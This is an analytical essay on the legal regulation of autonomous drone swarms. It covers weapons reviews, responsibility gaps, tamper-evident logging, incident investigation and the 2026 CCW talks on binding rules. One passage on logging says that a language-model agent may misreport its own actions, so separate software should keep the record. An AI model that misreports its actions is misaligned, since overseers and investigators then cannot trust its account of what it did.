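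### Whether the attack is the mission or each strike

Many of these duties apply to "an attack", so it matters whether the drones are carrying out one attack or 12. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify where one ends and the next begins. The United States has argued that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Some of the lawyers Bruun and colleagues consulted said that every shot is an attack, which would require a new legal assessment for every shot.

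Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, rejects both extremes in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*. He argues that treating each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while treating each activation as one attack would permit extensive autonomous activity. He would group strikes according to how close they are in time and space, with the limits depending on the context. In an example summarised by the Asser Institute, this makes one commander responsible for five attacks. The junction and the farm would probably count as two:

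| What counts as an attack | Attacks | Human assessments | What the 30 passengers are weighed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | 1 | One before launch | 12 lorries |
| Strikes close in time and place | 2 | One for the junction and one for the farm | 8 lorries |
| Each strike | 12 | One before every strike | 1 lorry |

A broad definition can therefore make a bad strike look acceptable by averaging it with 11 good ones. Britain and several other states declared when they joined the treaty that they would measure military advantage from the attack as a whole. But the duty to take precautions limits this averaging. Leaving out one lorry would spare all 30 passengers and still destroy the other 11, so an attacker who could leave it out should do so. The treaty also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one target.

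The commander also has to keep watching the mission under the broad definition. If the whole mission is one attack, the duty to cancel lasts until the final strike. If the attack begins only when the drones start comparing sensor data with a target description, the earlier flight is still covered by a separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

Kwik's approach is the most workable for a swarm because it gives a reason to treat some swaps differently. A drone that moves from one lorry at the junction to the next is still part of an attack that somebody has assessed. A drone that comes from the farm has joined a different attack, with a warhead chosen for another place, and a person should assess that change.

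### What an Article 36 review covers

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers normally ask whether:

- a treaty already bans the weapon
- it causes unnecessary suffering
- users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects
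- it is likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment
- it conflicts with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a test known as the Martens Clause

For a swarm of small explosive drones, the hardest question is usually whether users can direct it and limit its effects.

Article 36 binds the states that have joined the treaty, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not joined. Bo and colleagues list all the main duties they examine as customary law except weapons reviews, so states outside the treaty have no duty under Article 36. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous ones. A state that skips the review is still bound by the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but is more likely to find out too late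 that its weapon can't comply. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outside observers can rarely judge how thorough they are.

A swarm's behaviour can change even if its drones stay the same, whereas a shell has much the same effect whoever fires it and however many others are in the air. In the earlier example, five drones looked at a bus. The chance of an attack was 41% if any one drone could decide and less than 1% if three had to agree, but a lawyer who reviewed only the drone and its warhead would approve both versions.

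Adding drones to a swarm can also undermine its weapons review. Suppose reviewers approve a swarm of four because the operator looks at every target for 30 seconds. One operator with 25 drones may not have time to do that, and the approval would then rest on a safeguard that no longer exists. Software updates raise a similar problem if the reviewers relied on test results for an older version.

Oktenli wants weapons reviews to cover the composition rule. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. For a swarm that can switch in flight from control by a leader to control by auction, that means examining both modes and the switch itself. A language-model agent that only assigns targets should also count as a "means or method of warfare" and so be reviewed.

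Reviewers have no agreed standard for how reliable a weapon must be to pass. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and whether it should be compared with human performance, but conclude that it depends on the context. The experts Bruun and colleagues consulted seemed to agree that the law prohibits weapons that are "predictably unpredictable". That would cover a swarm whose developers know that its behaviour changes in ways they can't bound, but it gives reviewers little help with a swarm that works as intended on 99 missions out of 100.

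No treaty lists the changes to a swarm that require a new review. A reasonable test is whether a change affects what the swarm may attack, how much harm it may do, or where a person makes the decision. By that test, some changes need only a technical retest:

| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| A more reliable motor | No |
| A longer-lasting battery | Only if the drones may now search longer without contact |
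| New recognition software for the same targets | Yes, unless tests confirm the results the reviewers relied on |
| A leader decides instead of a vote | Yes |
| 25 drones instead of four, with one operator | Yes |
| Use in a town after approval for open desert | Yes |

Repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical. Reviewers could instead approve a set of limits, such as up to eight drones, a named rule and a maximum error rate. Engineers could make changes within them, but the drones would need a new review before anyone used them beyond those limits.

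### The responsibility argument

Even a carefully reviewed swarm can kill civilians unlawfully. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that nobody would then be responsible. Applied to swarms, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for an unlawful strike only if it was a foreseeable result of that person's decision.
2. A swarm can spread the decision to strike among many people, or leave it to software.
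3. Some unlawful strikes may therefore have nobody who is responsible for them.

Foresight is most clearly needed in criminal law, because a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. In the lorry example, the operator approved the targets, an engineer wrote the rule for handing targets over, and a planner chose the warheads, but none of them knew about the bus. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that a commander could plausibly blame a bizarre recognition error or an unexpected clash with enemy machines.

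Responsibility is harder to assign when software makes a decision than when several people share it. In an artillery strike, one soldier finds the target, another approves it and a third fires, but each can be responsible for his own part. There is a stronger argument that no one is responsible when software makes the choice that turns a lawful mission into an unlawful strike.

Foresight also becomes harder to define when failures are rare. If a swarm hits the wrong vehicle on 1% of missions, a commander can reasonably expect any particular mission to go well. But an official who approves 300 missions should expect about three wrong strikes, even though nobody can foresee which vehicles the swarm will hit by mistake.

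One reply is that the state remains responsible. The general rules on state responsibility require a breach of international law and a link to the state, but not a guilty official. The state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. This fills part of the gap, but Bo and colleagues point out that some of the rules on attacks may themselves depend on what people intended or expected. An unforeseeable malfunction might therefore not breach any rule, in which case the state wouldn't be responsible under these rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that compensation can't replace punishment, because only convicting a person of a crime expresses that the act was a wrong against the international community.

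Another reply is that commanders should answer for launching a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, holds that a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and withholding the order would prevent it. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must then know that the real battlefield resembles the one he has in mind. He often can't know that in a crowded area or when two swarms meet, but if he knows how little he can predict, he has a reason not to launch.

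Criminal law supports this reply only in part. It is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself. Commanders can also be guilty if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes. But a drone can't commit a crime, so there might be no subordinate's crime for which a court could hold the commander responsible. Bo and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat commanders as having effective control if they can monitor the weapon constantly, change its instructions and abort. A commander can't do any of these while the swarm is out of contact.

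A third reply is to settle the human decision when designing the swarm. Oktenli argues that armies must apply the law earlier, when they choose the composition rule, but that the law itself doesn't need rewriting. Vincent Boulanin and his co-authors also want states to set out in advance what each person must do, from developers to commanders. For the lorry mission, an army could name one officer to decide which targets drones may hand over, and require that officer to consider warhead size. If the officer ignored a known danger, investigators would know whose decision to examine.

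But naming someone as responsible doesn't give them real control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide, and that problems of this kind contributed to the downing of civilian airliners. It would be unfair to blame an operator in that position, even though they are easy to identify. Developers are difficult to prosecute because, under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

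The argument therefore establishes a gap only in individual criminal responsibility. Ordinary weapons leave a similar gap when they malfunction, but a swarm can widen it by making more choices after the last human decision. Early design decisions can narrow the gap if the person making them has enough time and information, and if there is a record of what that person decided.

### Records of a group decision

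A dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows why records matter. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used the drone to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every part of its missions, although Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. A reliable log would show which mode the drone was in and who selected the target.

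A record is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. One method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link, provided that a copy of the latest fingerprint is stored elsewhere. To reconstruct a swarm's decision, investigators would need:

- the original order, each approval, its time limit and the name of the person who gave it
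- the software version, settings and composition rule on every drone
- sensor recordings, the estimated probability for each target, and what raised or lowered it
- every vote, bid, handover and abort order, both as sent and as received
- the time of each event and the state of each link

Oktenli also wants the record to show when sensors disagreed and whether an assessment fluctuated before it settled. Because swarm members make decisions together, the record should include every member's log. A striking drone's own log might show that three of five members voted to attack. Only the other drones' logs could reveal that one of those three had voted to hold fire and that a faulty neighbour had changed its message.

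Logs of machine-learning software usually record its inputs and outputs, but not why it produced those outputs. Investigators therefore also need the exact model, so they can rerun it with slightly different images. Separate software should write the log, because a language-model agent may misreport its own actions.

Tamper-evidence proves only that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, so an unaltered entry can still be wrong if the sensor data were false. If five drones accurately record the same old video from one captured scout, an investigator might mistake their matching logs for five independent pieces of evidence. The log should show where each piece of information came from, and investigators should compare the log with evidence from outside the swarm.

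### Reviewing an incident

States must investigate suspected war crimes, but many useful inquiries begin with less serious suspicions. Armies may conduct routine assessments after a strike, safety investigations into technical faults, or administrative investigations into what people and organisations did. Bo and colleagues consider safety and administrative investigations especially important for autonomous weapons, because a breach may result from many small failures rather than one person's crime.

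If the swarm had killed the bus passengers, a thorough review could proceed as follows:

1. Ground every swarm with the same software and settings, and secure the records.
2. Use wreckage, witnesses and outside images to establish what the drones hit before relying on their logs.
3. Trace who approved the lorry, why another drone took it over, and whether any person or sensor detected the bus.
4. Replay the mission, changing one condition at a time, such as the warhead or the broken link.
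5. Compare what each person knew, or should have found out, with that person's duties.
6. Search earlier missions for the same fault, since other swarms may have repeated it.
7. Decide on compensation, discipline or prosecution, and on any design changes that need a new weapons review.

The reviewers should include technical experts and people outside the unit's chain of command. Critics say existing military investigations favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident in isolation. Outside investigators often can't correct this, because they usually depend on the state to share its evidence.

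According to Bruun and colleagues, governments and experts broadly agree that an incident isn't a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker took enough care, but they haven't settled how much care is enough. If testers had warned that handovers ignored warhead size and the army had fielded the swarm anyway, the state would probably have failed to take feasible precautions, even if no individual had committed a war crime. If the operator had seen the bus before the link failed and let the attack continue, prosecutors should examine that decision. But if the army had tested handovers properly, checked the road and set a short timer, and an unknown fault had still sent the drone to the junction, the deaths might have been a lawful accident.

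## International rules and how compliance could be checked

The law of war would help an inquiry judge the attack on the bus afterwards, but many governments also want rules to limit which autonomous weapons an army may launch in the first place. They have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but didn't settle whether it would be legally binding. The CCW works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision.

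### From guiding principles to an agreed text

In 2019 the member states adopted 11 guiding principles, confirming that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They also called for a suitable quality of "human-machine interaction". Bode observes that, in this and similar commitments, governments agree in general that people should keep control but leave unclear how much control is enough.

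From 2024 a group of government experts tried to be more specific. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as states commented on it. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a set of elements for an instrument, which are not a treaty and are not binding. He presented them the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN's transcripts of these meetings are automatic and unofficial, so their wording may be inexact.

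The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the Group of Governmental Experts and the lethal autonomous weapons systems it discusses, never mentions swarms. Its clauses would still apply to them:

| Draft clause | What it would demand of a swarm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, as the law of war requires | Tests of the whole group, since tests of one drone don't show how a mistake spreads | The acceptable error rate |
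| People limit the target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The same limits on every drone before launch | Whether the number applies to each drone or to the group |
| The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person | No learning in flight that alters target types or attack thresholds | Whether handing a target to another drone counts as a change |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or deactivates itself | An abort order that reaches every drone, or a timer on each | How long the timer may run |
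| States test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | Missions by the full group, with jamming and lost members | The number of trials |
| States reduce automation bias | Enough time for the operator to check each target | The number of drones per operator |
| States investigate and report incidents internally | Logs from every member | Whether other states learn of the incident |

The draft defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under this definition, 25 drones that share out their tasks could be a single weapon, and so could the drones together with a language-model agent that assigns their targets. But an army could argue that it has 25 weapons. If each weapon is limited to five engagements, the swarm is allowed five on the first reading and 125 on the second. Adding a sentence that applies every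 limit to all the members that share tasks, counted together, would remove the doubt.

The draft requires foreseeable effects and internal investigations. It uses "should" for the other demands in the table, so an army could launch a swarm with no time limit and still comply with that clause.

States argued longest over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Before the final adoption, the chair stated his understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have selected, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A swarm that can attack only the 12 tanks an officer has selected would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. The definition would cover a swarm that can search a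 valley for any tank, even if its commander only ever sends it against tanks he has selected.

### What the text lost on the way

Reaching consensus required a weaker text. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other activities that take place before weapons are used, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. In the December draft, the corresponding paragraph had told states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands. The omission matters for swarms because anyone who obtains the coordination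 software can copy it to other drones.

The text lost more clauses in the last days. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France was content with the result overall but said several matters still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the technical side of testing. Clauses on these matters are among those that would constrain a swarm most, because software updates can change how its members coordinate, and the Pentagon, in its Swarm Forge call, asks for drones that adjust their thresholds in flight.

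Before the March 2026 session, some participants objected that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft restored it and added a demand that weapons be explainable. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia then asked to put "adequately" before these terms, so that a weapon need only be predictable enough to inform human judgement. The qualifier is reasonable, since nobody can predict every movement of 25 drones that react to one another. But each army would decide for itself what is adequate, and one might accept 20 missions without a failure while another wanted 299.

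In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for two further limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't seriously risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of these weapons. Such a ban would have ruled out the test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters attacked whatever they found in an area.

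The other limit would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These are much less likely to be civilian by the time of the strike than a bus that had briefly carried soldiers, an example the ICRC gives. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July draft did not. Even with the limit, a swarm can mistake a bus for a tank, or hit a tank that has a bus beside it.

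### The dispute over a binding treaty

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

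Austria argued at the September meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes, and that differing national interpretations of the law could undermine it. Panama doubted that a group repeating ten years of discussions was worth the cost, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days if nothing changed. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was advancing faster than the talks.

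Russia replied that existing law is enough. At the same meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The claim about reducing harm has some merit, because a swarm that votes before attacking can make fewer mistakes than separate pilots. But that benefit depends on the composition rule, and if every state chooses its own rule in private, nobody else can tell whether that rule is safe.

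Reuters reported that the United States also opposed binding rules. The US statement in September asked for several years of work, more sessions, and expert subgroups on questions such as how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It didn't reject an instrument outright. These questions are hard to answer for swarms, whose behaviour can change with every update. But they are less convincing as a reason for refusing to negotiate, because a treaty conference could set up the same subgroups, and armies will go on buying swarms while the experts meet.

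Israel, which Reuters also lists among the opponents, raised a narrower point about when human judgement is required. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific targets, so he wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. That works for a strike on a tank seen seconds ago. But for the swarm that flew 15 minutes to the road junction, the commander's initially sound judgement was out of date by the time the drones arrived. A rule that omits the moment of engagement would need a strict limit on how long an approval lasts.

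China supports developing rules inside the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it kept its position general. It was more specific in a 2018 paper for the talks, which described the weapons of concern as combining at least five features, including that nobody can stop them once launched and that they learn beyond what people expect. Few armed swarms would meet that description, since any swarm with an abort button would fall outside it.

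Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua, citing The Guardian. Russian jamming gives Ukrainian units a strong reason to let drones finish an attack on their own, but the danger Russian drones pose to Ukrainian towns gives Ukraine a reason to want limits. A rule limiting autonomous attacks to military vehicles and radars would still allow many of Ukraine's uses, but Ukraine would gain little from it if Russia did not join.

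### The November 2026 outcome

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A News reports that the states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one possibility. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), drawing on AP, reports that the decision itself creates no new restrictions.

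Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, since the experts previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself by a deadline, but the states that opposed binding rules in November 2026 can do so again in 2028, when one vote would be enough to block agreement.

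Supporters of a treaty could instead turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and could start treaty talks that no single state can veto. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in October 2026. That is stronger than the previous year's Assembly resolution 80/57, which asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither resolution is binding.

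Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks on autonomous weapons, partly because the CCW includes the major military powers. The mine ban led many armies to destroy their stocks, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia, which never joined. A swarm treaty without the main makers of swarms would face the same pressure sooner, because its members would be giving up a weapon that their rivals were still improving.

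### Voluntary declarations

Outside the CCW, more than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, but Russia and China have not. It calls for senior officials to "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI, as Bode quotes it. It also calls for testing, training and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A government could claim to meet the call for oversight by having a senior official approve a swarm once, before it enters service.

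The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) have produced similar texts. The first, in The Hague in 2023, issued a Call to Action that mentions human oversight of AI systems. About 60 states endorsed the "blueprint" from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not sign. Support for even non-binding texts therefore seems to have weakened at the summits while support for the CCW's text was growing.

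States can agree on these declarations quickly, and the declarations can spread good habits among armies that want them. But they give states no way to check whether others are keeping their promises.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Compliance with a treaty limiting swarm autonomy would be hard to check. Arms control has worked best with things that outsiders can count or detect, such as missile silos or nuclear material, but a swarm's autonomy is in its software. Changing one line in a settings file may be enough to let a quadcopter pick its own targets instead of waiting for a person to approve each one.

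The attack also looks the same whether a person or the drone chooses the target. On the Maryland farm, an operator selected five points on a tank before the drones struck, while at the Swedish range the drone chose the vehicle. In both cases, a satellite picture or a video from the ground would show a drone hitting a military vehicle.

Inspectors who visited a base could examine the drones' software, but they would learn only what was installed that day. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, changing the software on each takes two minutes, and ten technicians share the work. They could switch every drone to an approved version in 200 minutes. If inspectors gave a day's notice, the army could do this before they arrived and switch back after they left. Even honest armies update their software so often that a month-old inspection is little evidence of what a swarm is running now.

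The chair's definition makes the inspectors' job even harder because it counts a weapon as autonomous based on what it is capable of, so they have to show that a capability is absent. Finding an attack mode would prove that the capability exists, but inspectors could miss a mode that is hidden or that switches on only when the drone loses its link. With a language-model agent there may be no separate mode to find, because the same model could assign targets with or without approval, depending on its instructions.

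States also have good military reasons to keep inspectors away from the code, which could reveal how the drones resist jamming. In September, Türkiye formally stated that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. It also rejected any reading of the report that would require constant direct human control. Other governments may share the concern about secrets without saying so.

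The CCW has no inspectorate. In November 2026, procedural disputes prevented its members from reviewing how they were carrying out the existing convention. A member accused of a violation could also block any collective response that needed consensus.

### Sealed records of attacks

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around some of these problems in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Other states would check evidence of the human decision instead of inspecting the weapon. An army would record what the operator saw and did in each attack, seal the record with a digital fingerprint, and keep it secret unless somebody questioned the attack.

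Armies could be required to send an international body the fingerprint of each attack record within five minutes of the attack. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the record. A common type takes up 32 bytes, so 10,000 attacks a day would produce only 320 kilobytes. If villagers later reported a strike on a market at 10:40, the body could ask for the record, recalculate the fingerprint and see whether anyone had changed the record after the original fingerprint was sent.

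An army that wanted to cheat would leave some of its autonomous attacks unsealed. To catch this, the body would need to learn of strikes from other sources and check whether they had been sealed. If an army left 10% of its strikes unsealed and outsiders could document 40 strikes at random, the chance that at least one lacked a seal would be 98.5%. But the army could say that the unsealed strike came from artillery or a piloted drone. The duty to seal would therefore have to cover every drone attack, including one by a single piloted drone, and many more armies would resist that broader duty.

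A seal also can't show that the record was true when it was sealed. Software could enter an approval that nobody gave, and video of the operator could be staged or AI-generated. The record is better evidence if it includes details that are hard to invent in five minutes, such as raw sensor data that match the weather and the wreckage. Even a genuine button press doesn't show that the operator looked at the target for more than a second.

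For swarms, sealing both the order before launch and the record afterwards would be more useful than sealing the record alone. Suppose an order sealed at 10:00 allows attacks on tanks within an area of 6 square kilometres until 10:30. If one of the drones hits a market at 10:40, the army has broken its own time limit, and investigators can establish this from the sealed order and the time and place of the strike, without reading any code. To prevent an army from sealing a hundred different orders and producing only the one that fits, the monitoring body would have to number the seals and require the army to open every order from the relevant hours. The treaty would also need to set maximum limits on what an order can allow, because an army could otherwise make every order very broad.

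This method fits the clauses on targets, time and area much better than the clause on human judgement. Governments would still have to open embarrassing records during or after a war, and a refusal would prove nothing. But the method would make a pattern of refusals visible and give an army that had followed its limits a way to show that it had.

### Inspecting tests

Inspectors could check how a state tests its swarms without seeing the source code. They could ask how many missions the whole swarm flew, whether testers cut the link or captured a member, and what happened after each failure. Watching a demonstration would be much less informative, because ten missions without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 26%. Inspectors would do better to examine the records of several hundred missions, choose a few, and ask the army to repeat them.

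The army could also deposit a fingerprint of the software version it had tested. If an enemy later recovered an unexploded drone, investigators could check its software against the fingerprint. A mismatch would be strong evidence that the drone was flying untested software, provided the enemy hadn't tampered with it. The fingerprint would also have to cover the drone's settings, because they affect its behaviour too.

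The proposals states made in 2026 are more modest. The United States wants voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their duties under the law of war, which it describes as a way to build confidence. India wants a forum for states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements and guiding principles at home. The December draft encourages states to share their practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Such exchanges could help an honest army with a weak testing system, but a government can take part and still withhold what it wants to hide.

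Shared test missions would go further. During the last session of the expert group, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held four workshops in which delegates worked through realistic scenarios and the legal questions they raise, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The workshops did not test weapons, but states could turn such scenarios into common tests. In one, for example, a swarm could lose its link to its operators before a bus stops beside a lorry approved as a target. Each army could run the tests on its own range and publish whether its swarm held fire, without revealing how the swarm made that decision. Other states could still doubt the results, but an army that published nothing would invite questions from its allies.

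### Incident reports, control scores and limits on size

Incident reporting between states would be easier to agree on, because it requires no inspection. The December draft covers only internal reporting, and the chair cut the relevant paragraph in September to avoid interfering in internal matters. A stronger version could require an army to notify other states within, say, three days if a swarm attacked outside its approved limits. Governments would tend to report the accidents that others had already seen. This matters less when a swarm hits another army, because that army already knows about the attack and wants to find out whether it was deliberate.

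The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea worked because neither navy wanted a collision to start a war, so both had reason to talk. Armies with rival swarms have a similar shared interest, because two swarms that launch drones in response to each other can escalate without anyone intending it. If both sides agreed to launch no more than 0.9 drones for each one they detected, each launch would be smaller than the one it answered. Neither side could inspect the other's setting, but an army that secretly raised its own would also raise its own risk of an accidental battle.

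States could also exchange control scores, such as Sahoo's Control Quality Score. These would be easy to publish but almost impossible to compare, because an army that allows more time between an operator's checks can get a higher score for the same control. Common limits would fix that, but each army would still supply its own inputs, and nobody has calibrated the score. An enemy could also use live scores to tell when its jamming was working. For now, the scores are more useful for comparing versions of one army's swarm than for comparing armies.

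A limit on the number of drones in a swarm would be hard to verify, because outsiders can count drones but can't see which ones are coordinating. An army with a limit of 25 could launch 100 drones as four swarms and let them merge in flight by sharing one task list. From the ground, this would look the same as 100 drones flown by separate pilots. The number of drones is also only a rough guide to the harm they can do, since some carry many small bombs and others a single warhead. A limit on how many armed drones one person may command would do far more for human control, because it would leave the operator time to look at each target, but other states would have no way to count the operators.
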